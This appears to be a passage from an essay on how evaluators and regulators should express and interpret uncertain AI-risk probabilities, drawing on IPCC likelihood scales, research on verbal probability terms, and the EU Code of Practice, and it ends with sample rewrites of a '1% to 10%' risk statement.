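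The study doesn't show whether the forecasters had single credences, because the tournament required a number from everyone, including anyone who thought several numbers were equally good. Rounding a band to its midpoint also assumes that the two convey the same thing, which is wrong for an indeterminate credence. The results show that forced numbers can contain information, so it may be worth recording one even if the evaluator doesn't consider it their credence. A reader with a good record of such numbers could learn from them, as the regulator did from the 200 claims.

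### How readers take words, numbers and ranges

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that it would topple Fidel Castro at about 30%. Their report to President Kennedy gave the plan "a fair chance of success". Its author meant that the chance was not too good, but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

More systematic studies have found the same problem. Dhami and Mandel's *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* reviews research from medicine, law, intelligence and climate science. For some physicians, "possible" covered a span of 63 percentage points. Patients tend to interpret words for risk as higher probabilities than clinicians do. In one study, people overestimated a 2 in 100 chance of a drug's side effects more when they saw only words than when they also saw the number. If readers interpret descriptions of AI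 risk in the same way, "very low" may alarm them more than a developer intends.

Phrases that people give similar numbers can also draw attention to different outcomes. "A small probability" draws attention to the event happening, and "unlikely" to it not happening. An evaluator could choose between them to make the same credence sound more or less worrying.

People who communicate a risk tend to prefer words, while people who receive the information tend to prefer numbers, especially when a lot depends on it. In a study of food safety, readers preferred a single number to a range, and policymakers have asked for single numbers too. But ranges don't seem to reduce trust in evaluators much. Dhami and Mandel report that people initially found a source equally credible whether it used words, exact numbers or ranges.

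If an evaluator has a single number, readers' preference for one is a good reason to state it. That preference doesn't show that the evidence supports a single number, and the review deliberately covers only probabilities that people could in principle put into figures. A reader who wants a number and gets only "1–10%" may well settle on the midpoint, so an evaluator with an indeterminate credence should say explicitly that the midpoint isn't their view.

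### The IPCC's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, reports the probability of a finding separately from the quality of the support for it. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the scheme. Each likelihood term has a numerical range, such as 66–100% for "likely", 0–33% for "unlikely", 0–10% for "very unlikely" and 0–1% for "exceptionally unlikely". Confidence has five verbal levels, from very low to very high. Authors judge it from the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and the degree of agreement, according to an explanation from the 2013 report reprinted by GreenFacts.

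The two scales resemble Keynes's distinction between the balance of evidence and its weight, but people easily confuse them. In a 2017 report on Russian interference in the US election, the CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin wanted to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had only "moderate confidence". The report included a guide to fourteen terms for probability, but none of them appeared in its key judgments. Friedman and colleagues think that in practice "high confidence" presumably signals a higher probability as well.

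An AI developer who adopted the IPCC's terms could describe a risk of 1–10% as "very unlikely, low confidence". That would be an improvement on an undefined "very low". But "very unlikely" covers 0 to 10%, so it doesn't settle a decision with a break-even point of 5%. "Low confidence" doesn't distinguish the two kinds of credence either, because it describes the evidence. Someone with weak evidence might have a single credence of 4% that would easily change, or might think no number is warranted.

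Definitions also don't help readers who ignore them. According to Dhami and Mandel, when readers saw the words alone, their interpretations agreed with the IPCC's intended ranges only 28% of the time. Putting the numbers in brackets beside the words raised this to 54%. When the definitions were in a separate table or a pop-up, only about half of the participants looked at them.

Jackson and colleagues report that experts at their workshop saw the appeal of an IPCC-like body that would combine independent models of AI risk. The experts also noted that the need for consensus exposes the IPCC to pressure from governments that want conservative estimates. A similar body for AI would face pressure from developers with strong reasons to play down the risk, so its agreed wording might be a compromise that expresses nobody's credence.

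### When a limit falls inside the range

Suppose a rule requires the risk of disaster to be below 5%, and the developer reports 1–10%. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* outlines a scheme in which regulators would face such cases. Developers would model the risk, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with a preset limit before certifying an AI system.

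If the range is an imprecise report of a single credence, the developer complies when that credence is below 5%. A developer whose credence is 3% complies even if nobody has established this yet, so the regulator can ask for the credence to be elicited more carefully before deciding. The regulator could also require the whole range to be below 5%, but that would be stricter than the rule it announced.

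If the range is an indeterminate credence, the risk is below 5% under some permissible functions and above it under others. The regulator must decide whether every function has to meet the limit or whether one is enough. Requiring only one is far too weak, because a developer with a range of 4–90% would pass. If every function has to meet the limit, a range of 1–10% fails, but this doesn't mean that the risk is above 5%. The developer may be able to comply by gathering better evidence. If the risk were above 5% under every permissible function, the developer would probably have to make the system safer.

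A limit on an unknown failure rate needs a different clarification, namely whether it applies to the mean rate or must be met with a given level of confidence. If a developer assigns a 60% probability to a rate of 1% and a 40% probability to a rate of 10%, its credence in a failure is 4.6%. The system therefore meets a 5% limit on the mean, although there is a 40% chance that the real rate is twice the limit. A rule that required 95% confidence in a rate below 5% would reject the same system.

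The comparison can also mislead if the model of the risk is incomplete. Jackson and colleagues note that many current methods may give lower bounds, because they cover only a fraction of the ways things could go wrong. They list as an open problem how to tell whether an estimate is a lower bound, a central estimate or an upper bound. For example, a range of 1–4% for three kinds of attack doesn't show that the total risk is below 5%.

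The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI leaves most of these choices to developers. The code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as one way to meet rules that the European Commission can enforce from 2 August 2026. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers who sign must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. They may express the estimate as a verbal score such as "moderate", a probability distribution or a range in the form "X-Y%". The requirement doesn't make them say what kind of range it is.

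Developers also set their own criteria for acceptable risk. Any risk tiers they use must be measurable and based on what a model can do, though the tiers can also take risk estimates into account. Developers must then add a safety margin that allows for uncertainty about the sources of risk, the assessment and the safeguards. For example, the margin should reflect how accurate similar assessments have been and the possibility that tests failed to bring out a model's full abilities.

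Developers may proceed only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable, which seems to put the burden of proof on them. If the criterion were a 5% limit, a developer with an indeterminate credence of 1–10% wouldn't have determined that the risk is below it. But the chapter doesn't mention indeterminate credences, and a developer could try to argue that its criterion requires only a best estimate below 5%.

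Adding a safety margin can mean counting the same doubt twice. Suppose tests suggest a risk of 2%, and the evaluator raises her credence to 3.5% because the tests may have missed something. If the developer then halves the 5% limit to 2.5% for the same reason, the system fails, though it would have passed the lower limit at the original 2%. Using the top of an indeterminate range has a similar effect if those doubts have already widened the range. Signatories have to explain their safety margins to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. They could use that explanation to say which doubts are in the estimate and which are in the margin.

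### Rewriting "1% to 10%"

If the range is an imprecise credence, the reviewer could write:

> I have a single credence that unrestricted release would lead to a disaster. My best estimate of it is 4%, and I am sure only that it is between 1% and 10%. More careful questioning should narrow this range even without new evidence. I suggest using 4% for decisions that have to be made now.

If it is an indeterminate credence, she could write:

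> The evidence rules out a probability below 1% or above 10% that unrestricted release would lead to a disaster, but in my view it favours no number in between. I have no best estimate, not even the midpoint. Questioning me further would not narrow the range, though new evidence might. Release is better if the probability is below 5%, and withholding is better if it is above 5%, so my beliefs do not settle the decision. I recommend withholding because its worst expected result across the range is better, but someone who gives less weight to the worst case could reasonably disagree.
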